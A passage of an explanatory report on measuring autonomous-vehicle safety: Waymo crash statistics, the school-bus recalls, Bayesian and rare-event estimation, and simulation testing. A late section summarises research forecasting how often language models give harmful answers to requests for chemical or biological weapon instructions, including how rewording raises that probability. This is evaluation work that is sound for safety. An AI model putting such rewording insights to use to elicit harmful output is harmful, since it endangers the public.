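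The evidence is much stronger for less severe harm. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Those 180 are nearly twice the 96 events that Kalra and Paddock required for an estimate to within 20 per cent. Only about three crashes involved a serious injury or a death, but even there the upper bound is 7.8, against 58 expected from human drivers. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction in these crashes is at least 86 per cent.

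These figures come from the company itself, but outside researchers have reached similar results from a smaller sample. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US insurers' road-safety institute (IIHS), reports the institute's study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read each crash description and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 in driverless operation. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

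Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not disclose their driverless mileage.

### What evidence from before the test can save

An assessor usually has some grounds for confidence before a car goes on the road, such as checks on a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop. Few assessors could honestly turn those grounds into a probability for every possible failure rate. If they choose a probability distribution for convenience instead, they add unjustified assumptions, which can affect the result more than the test data does when the test produces few failures or none.

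*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) offers a way round this called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only two beliefs: the probability *θ* that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal *ε*, and a lower limit on that rate, since some failures, such as burst tyres, happen however good the software is. Many probability curves fit these two beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

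Their theorem identifies that curve. For a claim that the rate is no higher than *r*, where *r* is above the goal, the worst case puts all the probability on just two rates. A share *θ* sits at some rate *x*₁ between the floor and the goal, and the remaining 1 − *θ* sits at a higher rate *x*₃. Write *L*(*x*) for the chance of the observed test result if the true rate were *x*. The assessor's confidence in the claim after the test is then at least

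*θL*(*x*₁) / [*θL*(*x*₁) + (1 − *θ*)*L*(*x*₃)]

When the test produces no failures, *x*₁ is the goal itself and *x*₃ lies just above *r*. The car is either barely as good as its makers hoped or barely too dangerous, and those are the two cases that a clean record finds hardest to tell apart. Solving for the distance gives, for 95 per cent confidence,

miles needed ≈ [ln 19 − ln(*θ*/(1 − *θ*))] / (*r* − *ε*)

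Zhao and colleagues set *r* to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and set a goal 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the car meets the goal needs (2.94 − 2.20) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸), or about 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. One who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million. An assessor who gives even odds needs 273 million, almost the same as the RAND figure, which uses no prior belief.

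The saving disappears as the claimed rate approaches the goal. To show a rate only 10 per cent above the goal, the assessor who is 90 per cent sure needs about 69 billion miles, while the zero-failure bound requires 25 billion. No amount of driving can show a rate below the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about how the probability is distributed below it.

A single death in the record raises the theorem's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The assessor said only that a good car's death rate lies between the floor and the goal. After a death, the worst case is that the rate is at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be almost impossible in a car that good, so the crash becomes strong evidence that the car is a bad one. This seems too harsh for a crash in which someone else hits a stationary vehicle, and a better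 floor would allow for such crashes. Raising the floor to one death per 100 billion miles cuts the requirement to about 710 million miles.

The method also applies to new versions of software. Suppose an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is at least as safe. The new version needs about 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the old version needed fewer because the assessor strongly believed it met the goal, whereas the belief that the new version is no worse is weaker.

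The results in these examples depend heavily on the figure of 90 per cent, which is hard to justify. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for track records, justifying it would take eight earlier systems, all known to be 100 times safer than human drivers. Showing by driving alone that just one of them was that safe would take about 27 billion miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues hope that backup systems without machine learning will be simple enough for conventional verification. That may well support strong confidence in the backup, but confidence in the whole car also depends on the backup detecting when it has to act.

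### Which rates large fleets can now measure

Kalra and Paddock wrote that developers could not show their vehicles were safe through driving alone, but Waymo has now done so for frequent harms. Its fleet has driven 271 million miles, enough to measure its rate of injury crashes well and to show that its rate of serious crashes is far below the human rate. Airbag deployments are also common enough to count, and Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer of them than human drivers have.

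Deaths at the human rate are a borderline case, which more driving may resolve. Waymo (2026) said that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a fleet with three fatal crashes in its record would reach the 579 million miles in the table around the end of 2027, if it had no more. But a fleet with half the national death rate would have about two more on average over that distance, and each would add more than 100 million miles to the total required. For an 80 per cent chance of showing that its death rate is below the national rate, such a fleet would need a total of about 1.5 billion miles, which would take nearly six more years at the same pace.

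Stricter targets require more driving. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours. Even with no deaths, they would support an upper limit of only 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, nearly three times the EU's indicative rate. Showing that a system is 100 times safer than human drivers would take more than 130 years at 4 million miles a week. Total mileage is also weak evidence of safety in conditions that make up a tiny share of the miles, such as encountering a stopped school bus.

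Waymo's total also combines many software releases. The company says that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that it judges each new release by other means before using it. Pooling makes sense for measuring the effect of the whole programme, but less so for an assessor who has to approve the next release. A release that stayed on the road for, say, eight weeks would cover about 32 million miles. If there were no deaths in that time, the data would support an upper limit of 9.4 deaths per 100 million miles, seven times the national rate.

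The evidence also comes late. Waymo collected these miles by carrying passengers on public roads, so someone had to let the cars operate before the record existed. A new manufacturer with 100 test cars still faces roughly the wait that Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016, more than a decade of driving before it could make even the simplest claim about deaths.

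## Checking a good overall record against one rare condition

Nearly all of Waymo's 271 million driverless miles were driven with no stopped school bus in sight, so only a small part of that record is evidence of how the cars behave near one.

### Counting encounters instead of miles

Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a stopped school bus once in 20,000 miles. In 271 million miles, a fleet would meet about 13,500 stopped buses. If it wrongly passed one in 500, it would commit about 27 violations. Even if one of these violations had injured a child, a fleet with Waymo's record would have had about 181 injury crashes instead of 180. A count of that size easily varies by 13 or so through chance, so nobody could find the fault by watching the crash rate.

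Suppose a regulator wants the fleet to pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000. Under the zero-failure bound, showing this takes 30,000 encounters without a violation, or 600 million miles of driving. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would meet 200 stopped buses a week, so it would need almost three years, and longer once school holidays are counted.

The wait could be much shorter if stopped buses are more common than that. In January 2026, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026). Three months earlier, the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. If "thousands" means 2,000 and the mileage had not changed much, the cars met a school bus about once every 1,000 miles, and 30,000 encounters would take only 15 school weeks. But Peña's count may include buses that were moving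 or had their signals off, and those encounters don't show whether a car stays stopped when the stop arm is out.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the US regulator NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. With both answers, an assessor could calculate violations per encounter for each version, which total mileage alone does not allow.

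### How the school-bus investigation began

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2025 because of one media report about the Atlanta incident. The car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and drove around the bus, passing both the crossing arm, close to the children, and the stop arm on the other side.

From its discussions with Waymo and the fleet's mileage, NHTSA inferred that other similar incidents had probably happened already. It was right, but by Waymo's account they fell within a few weeks. Waymo said in its recall report to NHTSA that the release responsible had reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, and that the first event it knew of was on 22 September, the date of the Atlanta incident. The fleet's total mileage would be good evidence of other incidents if the fault had been in the software all along, because a camera would be unlikely to have caught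 the only violation in 100 million miles.

Most of the documented violations were in Austin, where the school district counted 19. Atlanta's public schools recorded another six. In one Austin case, a car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and while the student was still in the road, according to a district letter reported by Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Waymo declined because it believed its recent software changes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

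Waymo's engineers had found the cause in October, while looking into a rise in such events. The software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as if it were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way. On 30 October a company committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and every affected car had it by 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

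At 2,000 encounters a week, the cars would have met about 14,000 buses in those seven weeks, so the 12 citations work out to roughly one per 1,200 encounters. The true violation rate was probably higher, since a citation requires a witness or a camera on the bus and an authority that follows it up.

### Violations after the fix

According to the Austin district's letter, quoted by School Bus Fleet, five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November. The software fix only began to reach cars that day, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software.

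That cannot explain what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also looking at the district's other reports, including one from two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

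The November correction would probably not have prevented the January violation. It kept the software from giving priority to clearing the road, but in January the software stopped the vehicle, requested help from a remote assistant and received a wrong answer. Several faults therefore contribute to the chance of failing at a school bus, and correcting one leaves the others in place. The software could have passed every test of the corrected rule without contacting a remote assistant.

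On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Claims Journal reports that most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that describes the regulator's filing.

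The fix may have reduced the rate of violations even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was on the road for about two months, whereas nearly a year has passed since the fix, and the fleet has been driving more in that time. Suppose there were 20 violations in 18 million miles before the fix and 30 in 105 million miles after it (invented numbers). Then 60% of the violations would have come after the fix, although the rate per mile had fallen by about three-quarters.

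Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If that covers 24 school weeks at 2,000 encounters a week, its cars met 48,000 buses without a citation. The zero-failure bound then puts the rate of cited violations below one in 16,000, which appears to satisfy the regulator in the illustrative case, who wanted fewer than one in 10,000. But if only one violation in four leads to a citation, the bound on all violations is one in 4,000. Both bounds assume that the software's behaviour around buses did not change between March and November.

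Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, one for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where a person is directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the intersection recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had already updated the software for that fault. It had no permanent remedy for the closed-lane fault and kept its cars off freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which involved a collision, and says that each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

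### Estimating how many surprises are still to come

People writing a test list will easily think of school buses and closed lanes, but they may forget rolling roadblocks. In a rolling roadblock, a police car weaves slowly across every lane of a freeway to hold back traffic. A Waymo car that encountered one in California tried to get past. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls that his first rolling roadblock confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

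Nobody can count the conditions missing from a list. It is possible, though, to estimate how often new kinds of surprise will turn up, using the record of earlier ones. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Let *N* be the number of surprises recorded so far, and *n*₁ the number of types that appear exactly once in the record. Then

chance that the next surprise is of a new type ≈ *n*₁/*N*

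Suppose engineers have logged 200 surprises, and 12 types appear only once in the log. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is about 12/200, or 6 per cent. If a surprise of some kind happens every 5,000 miles, a new type will turn up about every 83,000 miles.

This works because types seen once can stand in for types not yet seen. If an entry picked at random from the 200 had come last, it would have been new to the engineers only if no other entry was of the same type, which is true of 12 entries. If every type in a log appears dozens of times, the engineers have probably met most of the types common enough to matter, but if many types appear only once, many more are probably still unseen.

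The estimate depends on how the engineers sort their log. A rolling roadblock may be one of many entries under "police activity" or the only entry in a category of its own. The method also assumes that future surprises will come from the same mix as past ones, so a log from Phoenix may be a poor guide to snow in Denver. It estimates how often new types will appear, but not how much harm they will do. An assessor would want a separate estimate for surprises the car handled dangerously, but there may be too few of those to give a useful figure.

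### Heavy-tailed surprises

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer whose definition of an edge case appeared earlier, has argued that surprises on the road have a heavy tail, meaning that many types, each very rare, together make up a large share of the total. If he is right, a developer can find and fix surprises for a long time without making them much less frequent.

In two invented worlds, a car meets a surprise once every 10,000 miles on average. The first world has only ten types of surprise and the second has 10,000, all equally common. In each world, a fleet drives 10 million miles, and engineers then fix every type the fleet has met.

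| | Ten types | 10,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one given type | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Surprises in 10 million miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Types met at least once | 10 | about 950 |
| Types met exactly once | 0 | about 905 |
| Estimated chance that the next surprise is new | 0% | about 90% |
| Fall in the surprise rate after all the fixes | 100% | about 10% |

The two fleets have the same number of surprises, so their overall rates look identical before the repairs, but Good's estimate already differs between the two worlds. The engineers in the second world then make about 95 times as many repairs but remove only a tenth of the problem.

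More driving does help in the second world. The fleet would have encountered half of the types after about 69 million miles and 99 per cent after about 460 million. At its present pace, Waymo could drive 460 million miles in a little over two years. The example is optimistic because it assumes that every repair works first time and that no type is rarer than once in 100 million miles. In a real heavy tail, some types would be far rarer. Still, a fleet of thousands of cars can encounter much rarer types than the small test fleets of 2018 could, when Koopman made his argument.

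Many surprises are also harmless if the car has a safe general response, such as slowing down. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that its cars get through most surprises without badly hurting anyone. Koopman's argument is therefore strongest for conditions where the usual cautious response is dangerous.

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 was of that kind. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her, and she ended up underneath it. The software wrongly classified the impact as a collision from the side. It was programmed to pull out of traffic after such a collision, which is sensible when the collision is minor but dangerous when someone is under the car. The car moved off and dragged her about 20 feet.

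In its recall filing the following month, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven roughly 5 million miles without a human driver. The chance of such a collision over that distance was about 40 per cent at the higher rate and 5 per cent at the lower one, so the fleet would probably have had none. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the collision and also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

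### One program in every car

Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at once, unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes in different places. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones into freeway lanes with active construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Five others had entered construction zones in Phoenix on a single day in April. If such errors were independent and averaged one a day across the fleet, seven or more would happen on about one day in 12,000, or once in 33 years.

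When seven cars enter closed lanes because of the same cones and the same software, an assessor learns little more about the rest of the road network than from one car. Similarly, 1,000 clean passes by one bus stop are weaker evidence than 1,000 clean passes by different stops. The zero-failure bound assumes that encounters are independent, so on clustered data its upper limit on the failure rate is too low. Clustering can also increase the harm from one fault, because a road crew that has dealt with one stray car may face six more the same night.

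An advantage of identical cars is that one correction reaches all of them. Waymo updated its whole fleet for school buses in 12 days, and nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But the correction also restarts the count of clean encounters for the behaviour it changed. If the company changed its cars' behaviour around school buses every eight weeks, each version would meet about 16,000 buses at 2,000 a week. A clean record would support an upper limit of only about one violation in 5,300 encounters, or one in 530 at the illustrative rate of 200 a week.

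Deciding which counts to restart is also difficult. The school-bus fault came from a change to how the software predicted other road users. An assessor who restarted the school-bus count only when developers edited the school-bus rules would not have restarted it after that change. The safe policy is to restart every count that a change might affect, but nearly everything a car does depends on predicting other road users, so a change like this one would mean restarting nearly every count.

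The freeway fault shows that a corrected behaviour may fail again within months. Every car capable of driverless operation had the construction-zone remedy by 29 June 2026. The closed-lane incidents in the November recall began on 1 October. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the company's corrective actions. Waymo may have fixed one cause of the error but not another, as with the school buses.

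### Whether total harm is what matters

A defender of Waymo could reply that the public cares about how many people get hurt, and that attention to school buses distracts from this. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. The fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so grounding it for a month could lead to about 50 more injury crashes if people drove the same miles instead. None of the 25 violations documented in Austin and Atlanta led to a reported collision. It would be hard to justify grounding every car because of them.

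The Austin school district asked for much less than that, a suspension only during the hours when children travel to and from school. Suppose Austin accounts for a fifteenth of Waymo's current mileage, and a tenth of the driving there happens during those hours. The suspension would then remove about 27,000 miles a week. If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers in Austin as they are on average, this would lead to about one extra injury crash every 12 weeks. The benefit is less certain in Austin than elsewhere, because the insurers' institute found no reduction in crashes in its small sample there.

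Whether the restriction would reduce total harm depends on how often a violation kills a child. At 19 violations in about 14 weeks, a chance of one in 100 would mean a child's death about every 74 weeks, and preventing each death would lead to about six more injury crashes, most of them minor. If the chance were one in 10,000, preventing one death would lead to about 600 more injury crashes, and the restriction would look much worse. The record is not enough to tell which figure is closer. By the zero-failure bound, 25 violations without a death show only that the chance is no more than about 12 per cent per violation, and both figures are below that.

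Someone who cares only about total harm still needs to know about the rare condition, because its contribution to the total is unknown.

Comparison with human drivers is a stronger defence, at least against the charge that the cars are unusually bad around buses. In the January incident, five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. The car may have done no worse than the average driver on that street, but it and the five human drivers all fell short of the standard in the new UN rules, which is that of a competent and careful driver.

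The argument from total harm also applies mainly to whether the cars should stay on the road while a fault remains. It is a weak reason to leave the fault in place when a software update can fix it without taking any cars out of service. In December 2025, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers improperly pass school buses and decided on a recall.

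## Searching for rare failures with simulation and targeted tests

Engineers can simulate thousands of encounters with stopped school buses overnight instead of waiting for a fleet to come across them on the road. They can also use the simulator to search for combinations of events that make the car fail. The conclusions an assessor can draw from the results depend on what the engineers were searching for.

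### Any failure, the likeliest failure or the failure rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. In each, a simulated system has to obey a rule, such as never hitting a pedestrian, while the simulator introduces disturbances, such as sensor noise or another driver braking suddenly.

Falsification means finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system break the rule. A single example proves that the simulated system can fail. If the search finds none, the assessor learns only that this particular search did not find a failure.

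Most-likely failure analysis searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. It helps an assessor judge whether a failure is very unlikely or should be expected in ordinary traffic.

Failure probability estimation adds up the probabilities of all failing sequences. Only this task produces a number an assessor can compare with a target.

The results of a search for failures can be mistaken for an estimate of how often they occur. If engineers search 40,000 scenarios and find 12 crashes, the failure rate is not 12 in 40,000, because the search favoured dangerous scenarios. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that estimating the probability can serve all three purposes, since it also turns up individual failures, from which engineers can pick out the likeliest. But a good estimate requires finding many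 more failures than falsification, which can stop at the first.

### Why random simulation is slow

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw conditions at random, in proportion to how often they occur on the road, and count the failures. With a failure probability *p* and *n* runs, the tester expects *np* failures, and the count typically varies by about √(*np*). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(*np*). Reducing it to 10 per cent takes 100 failures, which requires 100 million runs if one run in a million fails.

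If each run takes ten seconds, one computer would need 32 years and 1,000 computers would need about 12 days. A target ten times stricter needs ten times as many runs, and a new software release may mean starting again. Arief (2025), in *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, recalls running simulations for about a month just to compare vision models that were 99.99 per cent accurate.

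### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of conditions *x* on the road and *q*(*x*) their probability in the simulator. After *N* runs, the estimate, in the standard form that *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives, is

failure probability ≈ (1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all the runs that failed

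Each run has weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so a crash in conditions the tester made 500 times more common counts as 1/500 of a crash.

Suppose a simulated car is following another. In one run in 1,000 the car ahead brakes hard, and the simulated car hits it in one of every 1,000 such cases, so it crashes once in a million runs. A tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half of all runs and gives each resulting crash a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 200,000 runs the tester sees about 100 crashes. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.002/200,000, or one in a million, with an error of about 10 per cent. Random simulation would have taken 500 times as many runs to achieve the same error.

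### How a precise estimate can miss most of the failures

Suppose the car has another weakness that the tester doesn't know about. Once in 100,000 runs, the car ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary lorry, and the simulated car hits the lorry half the time. This adds five crashes per million runs, so the true rate is six per million.

The tester draws the other half of the runs from ordinary conditions, without hard braking. The lorry appears in about one of these runs, and there is a 61 per cent chance that the car never hits it. In that case the tester will still report one crash per million, with a 10 per cent margin of error, when the true rate is six times higher. This is because the tester calculates the margin only from the failures that turned up.

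If the car does hit the lorry once, that crash has a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of each of the others, and raises the estimate to 11 per million. The method is right on average, but here many estimates are far too low and some are much too high. If the tester had made the car ahead brake hard in every run, the lorry would never have appeared, and no number of extra runs would have corrected the error.

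A tester can limit this problem by always drawing some runs from ordinary conditions, which DNV calls a defensive mixture. Those runs also put an upper limit on the crash rate in those conditions. In the example, there are 100,000 ordinary runs without a crash, so the zero-failure bound is 30 per million. The tester can then defensibly claim only that the total rate is below roughly 31 per million, which is much weaker than "one per million, to within 10 per cent".

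DNV's own method first finds the failures, using a statistical model to predict where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies and to choose new tests near it. The tester then samples heavily around that boundary, includes some ordinary runs, and calculates an upper limit on the failure probability at a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. DNV tried this on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and on a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. In both cases, the limits were tighter than those from random simulation.

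Arief reports that a method using deep learning to find the boundary needed 4.1 times fewer samples in tests on eight driving scenarios, such as unprotected left turns and other drivers running red lights. In case the boundary is wrong, he deliberately draws the failure region too large, so that the estimate errs on the high side. An assessor who needs only an upper limit can use this estimate, but Arief warns that it becomes loose when there are many variables and that it may be hard to ensure the region is large enough.

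### Working from near misses to failures

Some methods, such as multilevel splitting, don't require the tester to guess where the failures are. The tester measures how close each run came to a collision, keeps the closest tenth, and makes small changes to those runs to produce a new batch that comes at least as close. The tester then repeats the process with the new batch. If it takes six rounds to reach collisions, the estimated probability is 0.1 to the power of 6, or one in a million. In the ideal case, about 5,400 runs a round would give an error of 10 per cent, though producing each new batch takes further runs.

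This works well if the fault that causes a failure also causes near misses. A car that misjudges its braking distance will stop very close to the car ahead more often than it hits it. But a car that sometimes wrongly decides a school bus has its signals off may stop at a safe distance in every run until it drives past the bus, so the distances in the earlier runs would not reveal the fault.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues used it on ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. One version, as Corso and colleagues describe it, builds up a tree of possible disturbances by repeating four steps:

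1. Start at the beginning of the encounter and follow the disturbances that have scored best so far.
2. At the end of that known path, add a new disturbance, such as a pilot responding late.
3. Simulate the rest of the encounter.
4. Score the result and use it to update the score of every choice that led there.

A run scores well if the aircraft come close together and the disturbances are probable. Suppose one collision requires a single late response, which has a one in 1,000 chance, and another requires three separate events, each with a one in 50 chance. The search should settle on the first collision, because the three events together have a one in 125,000 chance.

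However, the most likely single sequence may not belong to the most common type of failure. Suppose one type of failure can happen in only one way, with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and another can happen in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹. The search would return the first type, although the second happens 1,000 times as often. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes the related criticism that falsification methods tend to converge on one failure and leave the others unexplored.

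### Test scenarios written by AI agents

Hodge and colleagues used language models to write the scenarios, and ran the whole system on a laptop. They tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in the right order without hitting obstacles. One model wrote a layout, another criticised it, and the first revised it. The simulator then ran the layout and returned measurements such as the number of collisions. If a layout caused trouble, the system wrote similar ones; otherwise it tried something new.

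They compared this system with two random generators. Each of the three produced 512 layouts, and the robot attempted each layout 50 times, or 25,600 attempts per generator. The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles in the layouts written by the AI agents. In 50 attempts at the worst layout, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, the robot had 89 collisions and ran out of time 15 times.

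The agents covered a smaller range of possible layouts than the random generators did. They mostly used the maximum of 20 tiles and 10 obstacles, while the random generators varied the numbers. Some of the agents' advantage may therefore come from crowding the layouts, and a random generator fixed at 20 tiles and 10 obstacles would have been a useful comparison. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both random layouts for breadth and the agents' layouts for difficult cases. The agents were searching for failures (falsification), so their share of failed attempts does not estimate how often the robot would fail in use.

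### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Language model developers have a similar problem of scale. They may test a model on thousands of queries and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst of the later queries from a small sample in which nothing went wrong. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

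Their method relies on the fact that a language model's answers vary. A query that gets a refusal today might get a harmful answer once in a million tries, and testers can often calculate that probability from the model's own numbers without waiting for the harmful answer to appear. The forecast then takes five steps:

1. For each of, say, 1,000 test queries, calculate the probability *p* of the harmful answer.
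2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. The highest is about one in 1,000 and the tenth highest about one in 100.
4. Plot the logarithm of that rarity against the score and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to one in 100,000 and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the line holds, it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. It would be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, and an exponent of 1.8 means a probability of about one in 60.

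Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. In 72 per cent of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten. If that figure and the 1.7 average describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method.

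The results were better for some other questions. Forecasts of how often a query would exceed a given danger level were typically off by a factor of six or seven. When the researchers sampled whole answers from one model, instead of calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence, the average error in the worst case was about 50 per cent.

In all these tests, the later queries came from the same source as the sample, so Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start asking different things. Their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the sample, whereas a real release might involve a million times as many.

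### What later studies found

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast. The scores must keep following the straight line far beyond the sample, and the sample must include the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one of these kinds is too rare to appear among 1,000 tests but common enough to appear among a million, the line will not account for it.

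They tried the method on real user messages marked as toxic, and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models. To fix this, they train the model itself so that its worst failures fall on the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, it cut the forecast error for one small model by a median factor of 3.3.

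*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to single queries. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collected answers from that version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe one. The results generally matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, choosing its most likely words, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them over 10,000 random attempts at each.

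Small changes in wording also mattered. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ when another model rephrased it. Brute force with 10,000 samples cannot confirm a figure as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², so part of the gap could be an error like the one in the lorry example. Even so, the higher figure shows that a clean result for one wording is weak evidence about how the model will respond to another.

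Angell and colleagues predicted the worst case among reworded requests using 30 per cent of them. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into two groups, so almost every request had versions in both. The result is therefore good evidence about new wordings of familiar requests, but not about new kinds of request.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids building an unsafe version by sampling only from the original model. It spends more effort on answers whose opening words seem to lead towards the rare event, much as multilevel splitting follows near misses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probabilities of even rarer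 events, from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, but the event is only that a particular token is the model's most likely next token.

### Checking a simulator against the real world

All these estimates of a car's failure rate assume that the simulated car fails when the real one would. Engineers check this in stages, first comparing simulated camera and lidar readings with recordings of the same scene, and simulated braking with measured braking. They then run the same scenario in simulation and on a track, often with a dummy in place of a pedestrian, and compare when each car begins to brake and how close it comes to a collision. They can also compare the simulation with recorded drives in ordinary traffic, although the other drivers in a recording cannot react if the simulated car does something different. These comparisons are the strongest evidence when the engineers did not use the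 same tests to tune the simulator. Regulators have their own rules for accepting such evidence.

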